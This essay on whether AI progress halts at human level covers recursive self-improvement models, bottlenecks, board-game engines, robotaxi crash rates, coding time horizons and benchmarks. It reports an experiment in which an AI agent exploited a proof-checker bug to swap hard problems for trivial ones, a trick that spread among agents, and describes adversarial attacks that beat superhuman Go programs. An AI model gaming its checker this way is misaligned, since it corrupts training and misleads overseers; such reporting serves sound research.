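In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues accept that the mind may be a kind of computation and that a human-like machine is possible in principle. But they claim that finding one by learning from data would take an astronomical amount of time and other resources.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The data consist of situations paired with things that people do in them. Dr Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some fixed length, that satisfies

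Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation described by n bits, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that people might show in s. Suppose there are 100 possible behaviours and people might show five of them. A random guess is then human-like 5% of the time, and Dr Ingenia's program only has to beat 5% by a small margin, ε(n). The method can fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success isn't negligible.

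The proof works by contradiction, using a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives examples, each a string of bits with a yes-or-no answer, and must decide whether some short, fast program gets every answer right or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. They are promised that one of the two is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard, so if the standard conjectures about computation are correct, no method can solve every case of it in a reasonable time.

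Suppose that Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could feed it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance and test the resulting program on new ones. If that program did better than chance after enough attempts, a perfect program must exist, and if not, there is almost certainly none. That would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is supposed to be impossible. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that Dr Ingenia cannot have such a method, that today's systems are "decoys", and that a human-like machine is astronomically unlikely in the next few decades.

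Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, identifies the mistake. Dr Ingenia needs a method that works on human behaviour, but the proof applies it to the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance, which could follow almost any pattern that a fast program can generate. A method that is excellent on human behaviour might be useless on those examples. The proof shows only that no fast method can learn every such pattern, and computer scientists have known results of that kind since the 1980s.

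To show that the argument must contain an error, Guerzhoy applies it to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The argument would prove that no machine could learn to label them, yet neural networks have done so since 2012. It would also rule out learning to tell whether a picture is brighter or darker than mid-grey, a trivial task.

Learning succeeds in these cases because the data have structure and the learner has suitable inductive biases (built-in tendencies to prefer some patterns over others). For example, the networks that first did well on ImageNet look for the same small patterns in every part of a picture. If a situation is described by only 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ possible situations, so a learner can see only a tiny fraction of them and has to rely on the others resembling those it has seen. Human behaviour has many regularities, but the proof doesn't use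 them.

Guerzhoy considers whether someone could repair the proof by finding a part of human behaviour that is provably hard to learn. People can carry out algorithms, including ones that encrypt a message with a secret key, and no learner could predict the output without the key. But another person couldn't predict it either, so this would be an odd reason to say that a machine isn't human-like. People also have small working memories, so they usually write down the steps of a long calculation, and the pattern may become easy to learn if the data include those steps. Guerzhoy hasn't proved, or claimed to prove, that human behaviour is learnable.

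Even a successful repair would not show that ability has a ceiling. The formula counts a behaviour as correct only if people might show it, so a brilliant Go move that no human would ever play counts as a failure. Van Rooij and colleagues may well be right in their separate argument that systems which seem human-like often turn out not to be when tested rigorously, but a machine can surpass people without resembling them.

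### How self-improvement could speed up or fade

If nothing holds machines at the human level, the next question is how quickly they might leave it behind. Many processes grow along an S-curve, which rises faster and faster at first and then levels off. Ord gives a standard equation for one:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

A is a measure of the AI's ability, t is time, k sets the initial speed and K is the level at which growth ends. If K is 1,000, the percentage growth rate falls by only about 1% as A rises from 1 to 10, and has halved by the time A reaches 500. Someone who saw only the early part of the curve could tell almost nothing about where it will flatten. Nothing in the equation implies that K is near human ability.

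Recursive self-improvement could make the early part much steeper. Ord starts from an economic model of research:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work, so doubling their number usually less than doubles progress. The exponent β reflects how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

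In the simplest version, A measures how efficiently AI systems use computing power, and AI does all the research. With a fixed stock of computers, a doubling of A then doubles the labour, because twice as many artificial researchers can run on the same machines. L therefore grows in proportion to A, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = kA^r, with r = 1 + λ − β

If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential and each doubling takes the same time. With λ at 0.8, r is 1.3 if β is 0.5 and 0.8 if β is 1.0. The table starts A at 1 and sets k at 0.5 per year, so that all three curves begin with a growth rate of 50% a year.

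| Years | β = 0.5 (r = 1.3) | Exponential (r = 1) | β = 1.0 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 21 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| 6 | 2,154 | 20 | 10.5 |
| 6⅔ | infinite | 28 | 12.9 |

When r is 1.3, each doubling takes about 19% less time than the one before. The first takes 15 months, and the times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into six years and eight months. On a graph, the curve approaches a vertical asymptote. When r is 0.8, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last, so growth is slower than exponential but never stops. In this model, diminishing returns alone can't produce a ceiling, though Ord notes that this results from the equation's simplicity, and that more flexible equations can easily have a ceiling.

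The outcome therefore depends on whether λ is larger than β, and nobody knows these numbers accurately for AI research. Shah and colleagues describe the evidence on software research as mixed, but think returns could plausibly be high enough for the explosive case. Early measurements may not help much, because after two years the explosive and fading curves in the table are at 3.3 and 2.5, and the error in real measures of AI ability is much larger than that gap. Returns can also change later, so even an accurate early estimate wouldn't settle whether the process will explode.

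The smooth equation also leaves out the time it takes to go once around the loop, from one improvement to the next, which Ord calls the generation time. If this time is fixed, only finitely many rounds can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so A is still finite on that date and there can be no asymptote.

In an extreme case, each round adds A² to A. Starting from 1, the corresponding smooth equation, with k = 1, goes to infinity after one unit of time. If each round takes one unit, A has only reached 2 by then. It then grows to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442, much faster than exponentially, but it never becomes infinite. The same is true if generation times vary but never fall below some minimum.

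An asymptote requires generation times that shrink towards zero fast enough for their total to be finite. The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff gave an example in 1985. If the speed of computers doubles in two years, and researchers who run on those computers then need only one year for the next doubling, half a year for the one after and so on, infinitely many doublings take four years. In practice, some delays are hard to shorten. Ord estimates that it takes decades to develop a successor to the most advanced chip-making technology and months to design better training for a model. Rewriting the software around a model can take seconds, but that alone would probably soon stop producing improvements.

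Even if generation times shrank very quickly, the equation would have to fail before A became infinite, because a finite supply of chips and energy can't support an infinite amount of research. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects A to literally become infinite, and he takes the asymptote as a sign that some factor missing from the model must dominate before then. The model could still be useful up to that point, perhaps across a very large range of ability.

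Ord finds a more complicated path plausible. Progress would start at the exponential rate that human researchers can sustain, then accelerate as AI took over more of the work and generation times fell. Once generation times couldn't fall any further, growth would settle into a faster exponential and eventually level off. AI progress also doesn't need an explosion to become hard to manage. If automation made it only ten times faster, a decade of progress would take a year.

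Efficiency also differs from intelligence. A system with unlimited computing power might still do badly at tasks where its answers can't be checked. Ord concludes that even a completed explosion in efficiency would not guarantee that AI had surpassed people in every area.

### Which bottlenecks could halt progress

Genewein and colleagues name seven bottlenecks between AGI and superintelligence. They consider the size of each an open question, so the last column summarizes where their arguments lean.

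| Bottleneck | What might relieve it | Halt or slow? |
|---|---|---|
| Good training data run short | Simulations, self-play and improved AI output | Probably only slow |
| Money, chips and energy can't keep up | Revenue from AI, more efficient systems | Could halt progress if it depends on scale alone |
| Large neural networks aren't enough | New components or a new approach | Probably only slow, but a halt is possible |
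| Research gets harder | Artificial researchers | Perhaps only slow it slightly |
| The abstraction barrier | Large groups of AI systems, learning from the physical world | Could halt individual systems, but probably not groups |
| Nobody can evaluate superhuman systems well | AI that helps to create and run tests | Could stall self-improvement |
| Governments or the public force a slowdown | Economic and military rivalry would push the other way | Could halt progress |

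Research has become harder in some fields. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. They think AI could more than make up for this, because effective compute grows fast enough that the same budget could run 18 times as many artificial researchers after little more than a year. But this argument covers only the thinking part of research, and 18 times as many researchers might spend much of their time waiting for the same laboratory or chip factory.

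Money is a bigger concern if progress depends mainly on building larger systems, because each step then costs more than the last and has to earn enough to pay for the next. Even with enough money, moving data between thousands of chips can take up a growing share of computing time. If progress comes from better algorithms instead, ability could grow much faster than cost, and Genewein and colleagues think economic limits might slow progress only slightly.

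Self-improvement needs a reliable way to tell which changes are improvements. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Paglieri and colleagues in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures at a simulated mathematics conference. When the agents struggled, one of them found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the others.

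A training process that relied on this checker would have rewarded cheating, even though mathematics is one of the easiest subjects to check. The problem is worse when a system is better than every available judge at a task with no formal rules, because people can no longer compare its answers with those of experts, or at least not quickly enough. Of the technical bottlenecks, this one is perhaps the most clearly connected to human ability, since it begins when people can no longer judge the work. It wouldn't necessarily stop progress in areas with reliable checks.

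A deliberate slowdown is the only bottleneck on the list that people could choose to impose at the human level. Genewein and colleagues think that a large accident, or a convincing near miss, could change public opinion and the law enough to make further scaling infeasible, even if it remained technically possible. Rivalry between states makes such limits harder to impose, and the researchers call coordinated global rules an elusive and perhaps unrealistic goal.

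## What happened in board games after machines passed the best humans

Board games give the longest record of what machines do after they pass the best people. Researchers have about twenty years of such results for chess, and their results for draughts continue to the point where machines played perfectly.

### How long it took to pass people

Chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner level to surpassing the best human, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). AI Impacts, a group that studies how fast AI develops, counts from 1957, when the first complete chess program appeared. That program was rated about 800 on the Elo scale of playing strength, which is typical of a beginner. The rating comes from a graph with no stated source, so the starting date is rough. The period ends in 2006, when a program called Rybka reached 2902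 on a Swedish list of computer ratings, above the human record at the time, Garry Kasparov's 2851.

*Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) gives the score of Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov as 3½ to 2½. The match had only six games, which is too few to show which player was stronger overall.

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) finds that programs took more than 30 years to go from beginner level to beating the best human player. Human ranks in Go run from 30 kyu for beginners up to 9 dan for top professionals. Programs were better than beginners by 1987, although this is based on informed guesses because early programs rarely played in tournaments. Grace dates the end of the period to 2017, when AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie.

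AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) measures draughts programs by their results against human players instead of by ratings. The programs took about 38 years to go from beginner to superhuman.

| Task | Human beginner level | Superhuman | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 |
| English draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
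| Labelling photographs (ImageNet) | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

The last row comes from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020). Its beginner level is the median result of five people, and its top level is one trained annotator with a 5.1% error rate. Nobody competes at labelling photographs, so a talented person who practised for years might do much better than that annotator. AI's crossing of the human range in chess and Go probably looks slow partly because so many people have spent their lives raising the human record.

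Chess programs kept improving after they passed that record, with no noticeable slowdown. By July 2020 the best rating on the Swedish list was 3558, a gain of 656 points in 14 years. That is more than the gap on the human rating scale between the record and a FIDE Master, who ranks in roughly the top 5% of tournament players.

### What the ratings mean

Elo's formula turns the difference between two ratings into an expected score:

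E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

E is the average score per game that player A can expect against player B, where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. Players with equal ratings each expect 0.5, and a player rated 200 points above the opponent expects about 0.76.

Shah and colleagues compare the best engine's 2024 rating of 3643 with the human record of 2882, which Magnus Carlsen set in 2014, probably with some help from what players had learned from engines. With a gap of 761 points, the Elo formula gives the engine an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−761/400)), or about 0.988 points per game. Over 100 games, Carlsen at that peak would be expected to score a little over one point, roughly two draws and 98 losses.

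This calculation treats two separate scales as one. Ratings mean something only within a pool of players who play each other. *Giraffe* (2015), a paper on a self-taught chess engine, notes that people and computers had played too few officially rated games to connect their pools. The same problem affects the 2006 date for Rybka.

Even the engine lists give different ratings. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that Stockfish, the leading chess engine, was rated 3652 in April 2026 on the main list of CCRL, a group of engine testers. In December 2026, Pohl (2026), who runs long matches between versions of Stockfish, rated the latest release 3905 and a newer test version 3920. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, gives the engine Reckless 4101 at Fischer Random chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back row. Pohl calls these numbers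 "Celo", for computer Elo, because superhuman engines cannot realistically be placed on the human scale.

Engines are still clearly stronger than people. If the true gap were 300 points smaller than Shah and colleagues assume, the engine's expected score would still be 0.93. In 2020 Stockfish's developers estimated that their program could match the human champion with a thousandth of the champion's thinking time. Onmanorama (2025) quoted Carlsen as saying "No, no chance" about playing strong engines.

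The formula also supports Grace's date for Go. In October 2017 a new version of AlphaGo won 89 of 100 games against the version that had played Ke Jie, which implies a lead of about 363 points. If the older version had even an 11% chance of winning a game against Ke Jie, the new one should have had at least a 50% chance against him. This assumes that strength can be measured on a single scale, so that a player who beats the winner of a match would also beat the loser.

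### Perfect play as an end point

In chess, Go and draughts, both players see the whole board and nothing depends on chance. In principle, someone could list every finished position and work backwards to the start. A position is won if some move leaves the opponent in a lost position, lost if every move leaves the opponent in a won one, and drawn otherwise. The result for the starting position is called the game's value under perfect play. No player, however intelligent, can get a better result than that against an opponent who makes no mistakes, so there is a limit to how well anyone can play these games.

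*Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of solution. An ultra-weak solution gives only the result of perfect play from the starting position. A weak solution also gives a practical strategy for achieving that result from the start of the game. A strong solution does both for every position that could arise.

Draughts is weakly solved, which means that the result of perfect play from the starting position is known. It is a draw. *Checkmate for checkers* (Geller, 2007) reported that a program had become unbeatable at the game, 13 years after machines had passed the best humans. AI Impacts points out that a program could still get better at beating weaker players. Several moves may all preserve the draw against perfect play, but some are more likely to lead a person into a mistake.

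Othello has about 10²⁸ possible positions, far more than draughts. Takizawa proved that it is also a draw, as expert players had predicted. The proof needed to examine only a small part of the game, because showing that a player can hold a draw requires just one good reply to each of the opponent's moves. Takizawa used predicted scores to choose positions with 36 empty squares, then had a supercomputer solve them exactly. Wherever the exact result contradicted the prediction, the method selected more positions to solve, until the proof had no gaps. The finished program looks up its moves until 36 squares are left and calculates the rest, so it never loses.

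A superhuman program can still be far from perfect play. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) describes a program trained with AlphaZero's method to play Connect Four, a game with a known solution. Over 60 games, the program's moves matched a perfect solver's 78.5% of the time, and it never played a flawless game. Its first mistake usually came in the first two moves. The solver chooses the quickest win, so some of these mistakes may only have delayed a victory, but in one game that the researchers followed closely, the position changed between won, drawn and lost. Adding the solver's answers to the training raised the match rate to 84.9%, but the program still never played a flawless game.

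The same addition worked much better at Chomp, in which players take turns biting pieces out of a grid. On one board size, the program went from playing no flawless games to playing 60 out of 60 flawlessly. But this kind of help is available only for games that somebody can already solve.

### How close chess engines are to perfect play

Nobody has solved chess. Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, argues that it is a draw with perfect play and that ratings must stop rising at around 4000, because a strong enough engine can always hold the draw. The reasoning is sound if chess is a draw, but the figure is a guess. One reader had estimated 3700 to 3800 by extrapolating from the share of draws in engine games. Such figures also depend on which rating list is used, and the engine Reckless is rated 4101 on one list.

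How often the best engine would lose to a perfect player is a more useful measure of the distance between them. If the engine lost 20% of games and drew the rest, the perfect player would score 0.6 points per game, which corresponds to a rating only 70 points higher. If the engine lost 5% and drew the rest, the gap would be about 17 points. These loss rates are hypothetical, because no perfect player exists to test the engine against.

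Draws between engines are indirect evidence. The forum thread *CCRL draw percentage?* lists draw rates of 48% to 60% for leading engines in 2015 and 2016. The rates show no clear trend and come from games against mixed opposition, so they don't establish that draws were becoming more common. Current engine tests are more informative. Pohl starts games from unbalanced openings that give White an advantage, picking one at random for each pair of games. Even so, 63.4% of 39,000 games ended in draws. White won 36.5%, and Black won just 41 games, about one in a thousand. The top engines almost never lose from the better starting position and usually draw from the worse one.

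Engines are still improving, though. Against Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, the June 2023 version won about 8% of its games in these tests and lost about 34%. Stockfish's developers rate version 19 up to 44 points above version 18, released that January, but the top rating on the CCRL list rose only 9 points between 2024 and April 2026. Draws probably explain much of the difference. An engine that wins ten games in 100 and draws the rest rates 35 points above its opponent. If the openings are so safe that it wins only two, it rates 7 points above.

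Engines may play almost perfectly from the normal starting position but less accurately from difficult ones. A run of draws wouldn't prove that they play perfectly, since two engines with the same weakness could keep drawing without either exploiting it.

### When human help stopped improving the engines

Early chess engines contained a lot of human knowledge. Canaan and colleagues describe how experts helped write the rules Deep Blue used to judge positions, and how it used a database of opening moves. Stockfish also relied on human-written rules until version 12 added a neural network in 2020. Doggers reported that this version was 130 Elo points stronger. In February 2024 Stockfish's developers removed the human-written evaluation altogether, presumably because it no longer contributed enough to be worth keeping.

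Stockfish's network now learns from billions of positions scored by another engine, Leela Chess Zero. People still make Stockfish stronger by writing the search program and designing the network, although their judgement of chess positions no longer improves it. Stockfish's developers credit a large community effort for the new network in version 18.

It is harder to say when a human partner stopped being useful during a game. The 2019 *American Scientist* article relied on the example of teams of people and programs that had beaten the best programs. A partner can help only by noticing the engine's mistakes, and chances to do so must be rare with an engine that would take nearly every point from the world champion. But this is an inference from ratings, and a direct test would have to compare an engine alone with the same engine plus a strong player.

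### Simple strategies that beat superhuman Go programs

Go has about 10¹⁷² possible states, too many to solve the game exactly, so nobody can measure how far the best programs are from perfect play. Researchers have found very poor strategies that still beat superhuman programs, which means the programs are well short of perfect play in at least some positions.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Such programs normally learn by playing against themselves, but the researchers trained an attacker against a fixed copy of KataGo and let the attacker check how KataGo's network would respond to any position. When KataGo played without searching ahead, the first successful attacker got it to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points.

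The researchers blocked that trick and trained a new attacker. It lets KataGo form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it before KataGo defends it. The attack won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, although training the attacker took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It still won 72% when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move. The attack also works on other leading Go programs, and human experts have learned to use it without a computer's help.

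Amateurs beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, so no single rating scale can rank them all. Beating a strong program is therefore not always a sign of strength, though Grace's inference about Ke Jie may well still hold, because neither AlphaGo version was built to exploit the other.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to repair the program and trained new attackers against each.

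| Defence | New attacker's win rate | Search by the defender (positions per move) |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo's own extra training on ring positions, December 2023 | 65% | 4,096 |
| The same, with more training, May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| A different kind of neural network | 78% | 65,536 |

KataGo's extra training did protect it well against the original attack, and some new attacks worked only when the defender examined few positions per move. One attacker beat the program from the nine-round defence in 81% of games when that program examined 512 positions per move, but in only 4% when it examined 4,096. Still, every defence lost often to an opponent it hadn't trained against, and most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. Another attack got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason and then used a rule against repeating positions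 to stop it from recapturing.

Since a different kind of network had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it. A program that plays only copies of itself may never encounter the odd positions that a different opponent would create. Training against any one known attack takes little computing power, so training against enough of them might eventually remove the weakness. But attacks are harder to find. In the nine-round experiment, finding them took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them. Networks newer than the one from May 2024 may do better, but nobody seems to have shown one that withstands newly trained attackers.

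People can easily see when a ring of stones is in danger, and the variations that fool KataGo make little difference to them. A human partner who only watched for rings could therefore make KataGo harder to beat, so a machine that outplays every person in ordinary games may still benefit from a person's help.

Similar weaknesses occur outside board games. In 2019 OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 beat the world champion team and then won 99.4% of its competitive games against the public over four days. Canaan and colleagues note that one human team still beat it ten times in a row.

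### What carries over to open tasks

Board games support the claim that AI progress doesn't naturally stop at human level. Chess programs kept improving for two decades after they passed the best players. But a program can always check who won a game, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and AI, notes that the rules also make a game much narrower than reality. The speed of progress in games is therefore a poor guide to progress on tasks where success is hard to judge. The crossing times in the table also vary too much to predict the next one.

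Open tasks also can't be solved the way a board game can. Nobody can list all the positions in running a hospital and work backwards to a perfect strategy, because there is no fixed set of moves and people disagree about what counts as winning. Some open tasks may have limits on performance for other reasons, such as chance, but there won't be a proof of those limits like Takizawa's.

The measurement problems seen in board games probably carry over to other areas of AI. When chess engines became so strong that ordinary openings no longer showed which was better, testers needed harder openings to see any progress. Similarly, a flat score on an easy benchmark may reflect the benchmark's limits more than a lack of progress in the machines.

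Tseng and colleagues expect blind spots to be even harder to remove from open-ended tasks, since Go is small and well defined and its programs play far better than people. That seems right wherever someone gains by making the machine fail, as in fraud detection or computer security. Blind spots matter less in a system that translates recipes, because its users aren't searching for a sentence that breaks it. Its average performance is a better guide to its usefulness than its worst failures.

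## Results in driving, code writing and mathematics

Driving, programming and mathematics mostly lack contests like those in chess and Go. Researchers therefore have to choose a measure, such as crashes, finished tasks or solved problems, and a group of people to compare the machine with, who are rarely the best in the world.

### Crash rates on city streets

By the end of June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had run its cars for 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo calculates that they had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% lower than the rate of 3.77 for human drivers in the same places. For crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, the rate was 0.01 for Waymo and 0.21 for human drivers. Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to compare deaths separately.

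The human figure is an estimate. Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and mileage data from the counties where Waymo's cars operate. They count only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road the cars use, and they give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because crashes are more frequent in dense areas. Then they raise the human injury rate, since a federal study estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. This last correction favors Waymo but doesn't change the result much. Without it, the human rate would be about 3.77 × 0.68, or 2.6, and Waymo's cars would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes.

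A bigger limitation is that the baseline covers everyone who drives, including people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Sober, attentive drivers should do better than this average, but nobody knows how many miles they drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than human-driven cars from recent model years, so newer cars don't explain the difference. The evidence shows that Waymo drives much better than the average driver on these streets, but not that it drives better than the best people, which "superhuman" would require.

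Waymo did this analysis itself, using public crash reports and peer-reviewed methods. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety did an independent study, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers reviewed crashes from about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024 and counted the 64 they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people.

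IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%. Reportable crashes overall were 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Both studies depend on Waymo for mileage data, which companies don't have to disclose. Still, the close agreement on injury crashes makes it hard to dismiss Waymo's figure as a product of the company's choices.

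Waymo's analysis leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven relatively little. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Fortune reported that several cars had entered a construction closure and that one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, while its city service continued at more than half a million rides a week. According to the company, the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not have changed its crash rate even if the analysis had included freeways. A human driver who tried to get past a police roadblock, however, would probably lose their licence.

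### Crashes that no driver can prevent

Even a perfect driver would be in some crashes. A car waiting at a red light can't do much about a lorry that fails to stop behind it. Waymo breaks its injury crashes down by type and estimates how many such crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
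| One vehicle only | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Waymo has almost eliminated the crashes that a driver can cause alone. Front-to-rear crashes have fallen much less and now make up about half of its injury crashes, compared with about a sixth for human drivers. Waymo gives no data on fault, so these counts don't show how often another driver hit a Waymo car from behind.

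If all 88 crashes happened this way and no driving skill could have prevented them, Waymo's rate could never fall below 88/271.3, or 0.32 injury crashes per million miles, and the reduction could never exceed about 91%. The average distance between injury crashes could not rise above about 3.1 million miles, roughly twice Waymo's present figure, whereas in Ord's example of reliability the average run between mistakes could grow without limit.

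The true floor may be lower, because a car that brakes gently and never stops without warning is easier to follow. It may also be higher, since other people's mistakes cause some of the remaining crash types. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and put their software in the place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had set it off, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. In the rest, it couldn't escape the other driver's mistake even though it was alert and reacted fast. These are the company's own simulations, and they cover one city.

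The lowest achievable crash rate also depends on who else is on the road. It would fall as machines replaced human drivers, because many of the front-to-rear crashes would presumably disappear. Even if machines drove every car, mechanical failures, falling trees and people stepping out from behind parked vans would still cause some crashes.

### The length of task that AI can finish

For programming, the most widely cited measure is the time horizon, from a nonprofit evaluator called METR. METR hires skilled programmers, with about five years of experience on average, and times them on software tasks. It then gives the same tasks to AI agents, which are models that use tools and carry out many steps on their own. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how its researchers fit a curve to the results, which one can write as

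p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance that the agent completes a task that takes a person time t, and b controls how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the value of t at which p is one half.

An agent that succeeds half the time isn't much use unless somebody can easily check its work. If we set b = 1 for simplicity, the curve gives an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours an 80% chance on tasks of 10 hours and a 99% chance only on tasks of about 24 minutes. METR publishes horizons for 50% and 80% success but not for 99%, which would take many more tasks, all of them very short.

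Time horizons grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 (2019) to about 2 hours for o3 (2025) and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (early 2026), according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), in November 2026. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The article puts the doubling time at 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year.

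The trend in time horizons is better established than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

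Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Part of the early growth in task length may have come from crossing this range, where difficulty barely rises.

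METR has also had trouble finding tasks that are hard enough. In January, METR (2026) acknowledged that its set contained few tasks beyond the newest models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks, but METR can't keep doing this indefinitely, because it can hardly hire people to spend a year on each of several hundred tasks. Software projects can be any length, so the horizon has no maximum, and it will probably keep growing after METR can no longer measure it.

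METR calculates its human times only from successful attempts, and its programmers sometimes fail, so a time horizon doesn't show whether an agent outperforms people. An agent that completes half of all week-long tasks may be better or worse than a typical programmer, depending on how many of those tasks the programmer would complete.

### Passing tests and producing software

SWE-bench Verified, an older coding benchmark, consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model writes a change to the code, which must pass tests that the model can't see. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, according to a September 2026 account by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Some of the problems had appeared in models' training data, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

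The tests also accepted work that the projects wouldn't have wanted. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months* reports that human maintainers rejected half of the changes that had passed, because of poor code quality or broken conventions. So one problem made the scores too low, and two others made them too high. Near the top of the scale, a gain of a few points may come from memorized answers or luck with a faulty test as easily as from better programming.

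In October 2026 the coding company Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0, a test that grades each code change on whether the project's maintainer would accept it into the software. In November Anthropic reported that its Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest of the models it compared. Scores on any fixed test stop at 100%, and judging by progress on SWE-bench Verified, models could get near that within a few years. People would then learn little from the test about how well models handle harder projects.

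In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, from July 2026, He and colleagues followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share later undone didn't rise, which is good evidence that quality held up in at least one respect. But the doubled count may not mean doubled output, because developers ordered to double it can also split their work into smaller pieces.

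MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that Demirer, Musolff and Yang had found coding activity rose by as much as 180% with AI, while releases of finished software rose by only 30% and downloads didn't rise to match.

A calculation shows how both figures can be true. Suppose coding takes a share s of the time needed for a release, AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast, and nothing else speeds up. Each release then takes (1 − s) + s/2.8 times as long as before. For releases to rise by 30%, this must equal 1/1.3, which gives s ≈ 0.36. Under these assumptions, even instant coding would raise releases by only about 56%, because deciding what to build, reviewing it and testing it would take as long as before. The real process is more complicated, and AI may speed up those steps too. But the result fits Narayanan and Kapoor's point that slow work on products and organisations comes between a new ability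 and its economic effect.

### Mathematics in the autumn of 2026

In mathematics, AI has gone beyond what the whole profession had managed on some famous problems. The most prominent are two of the Millennium Prize problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars in 2000. One concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of a fluid:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

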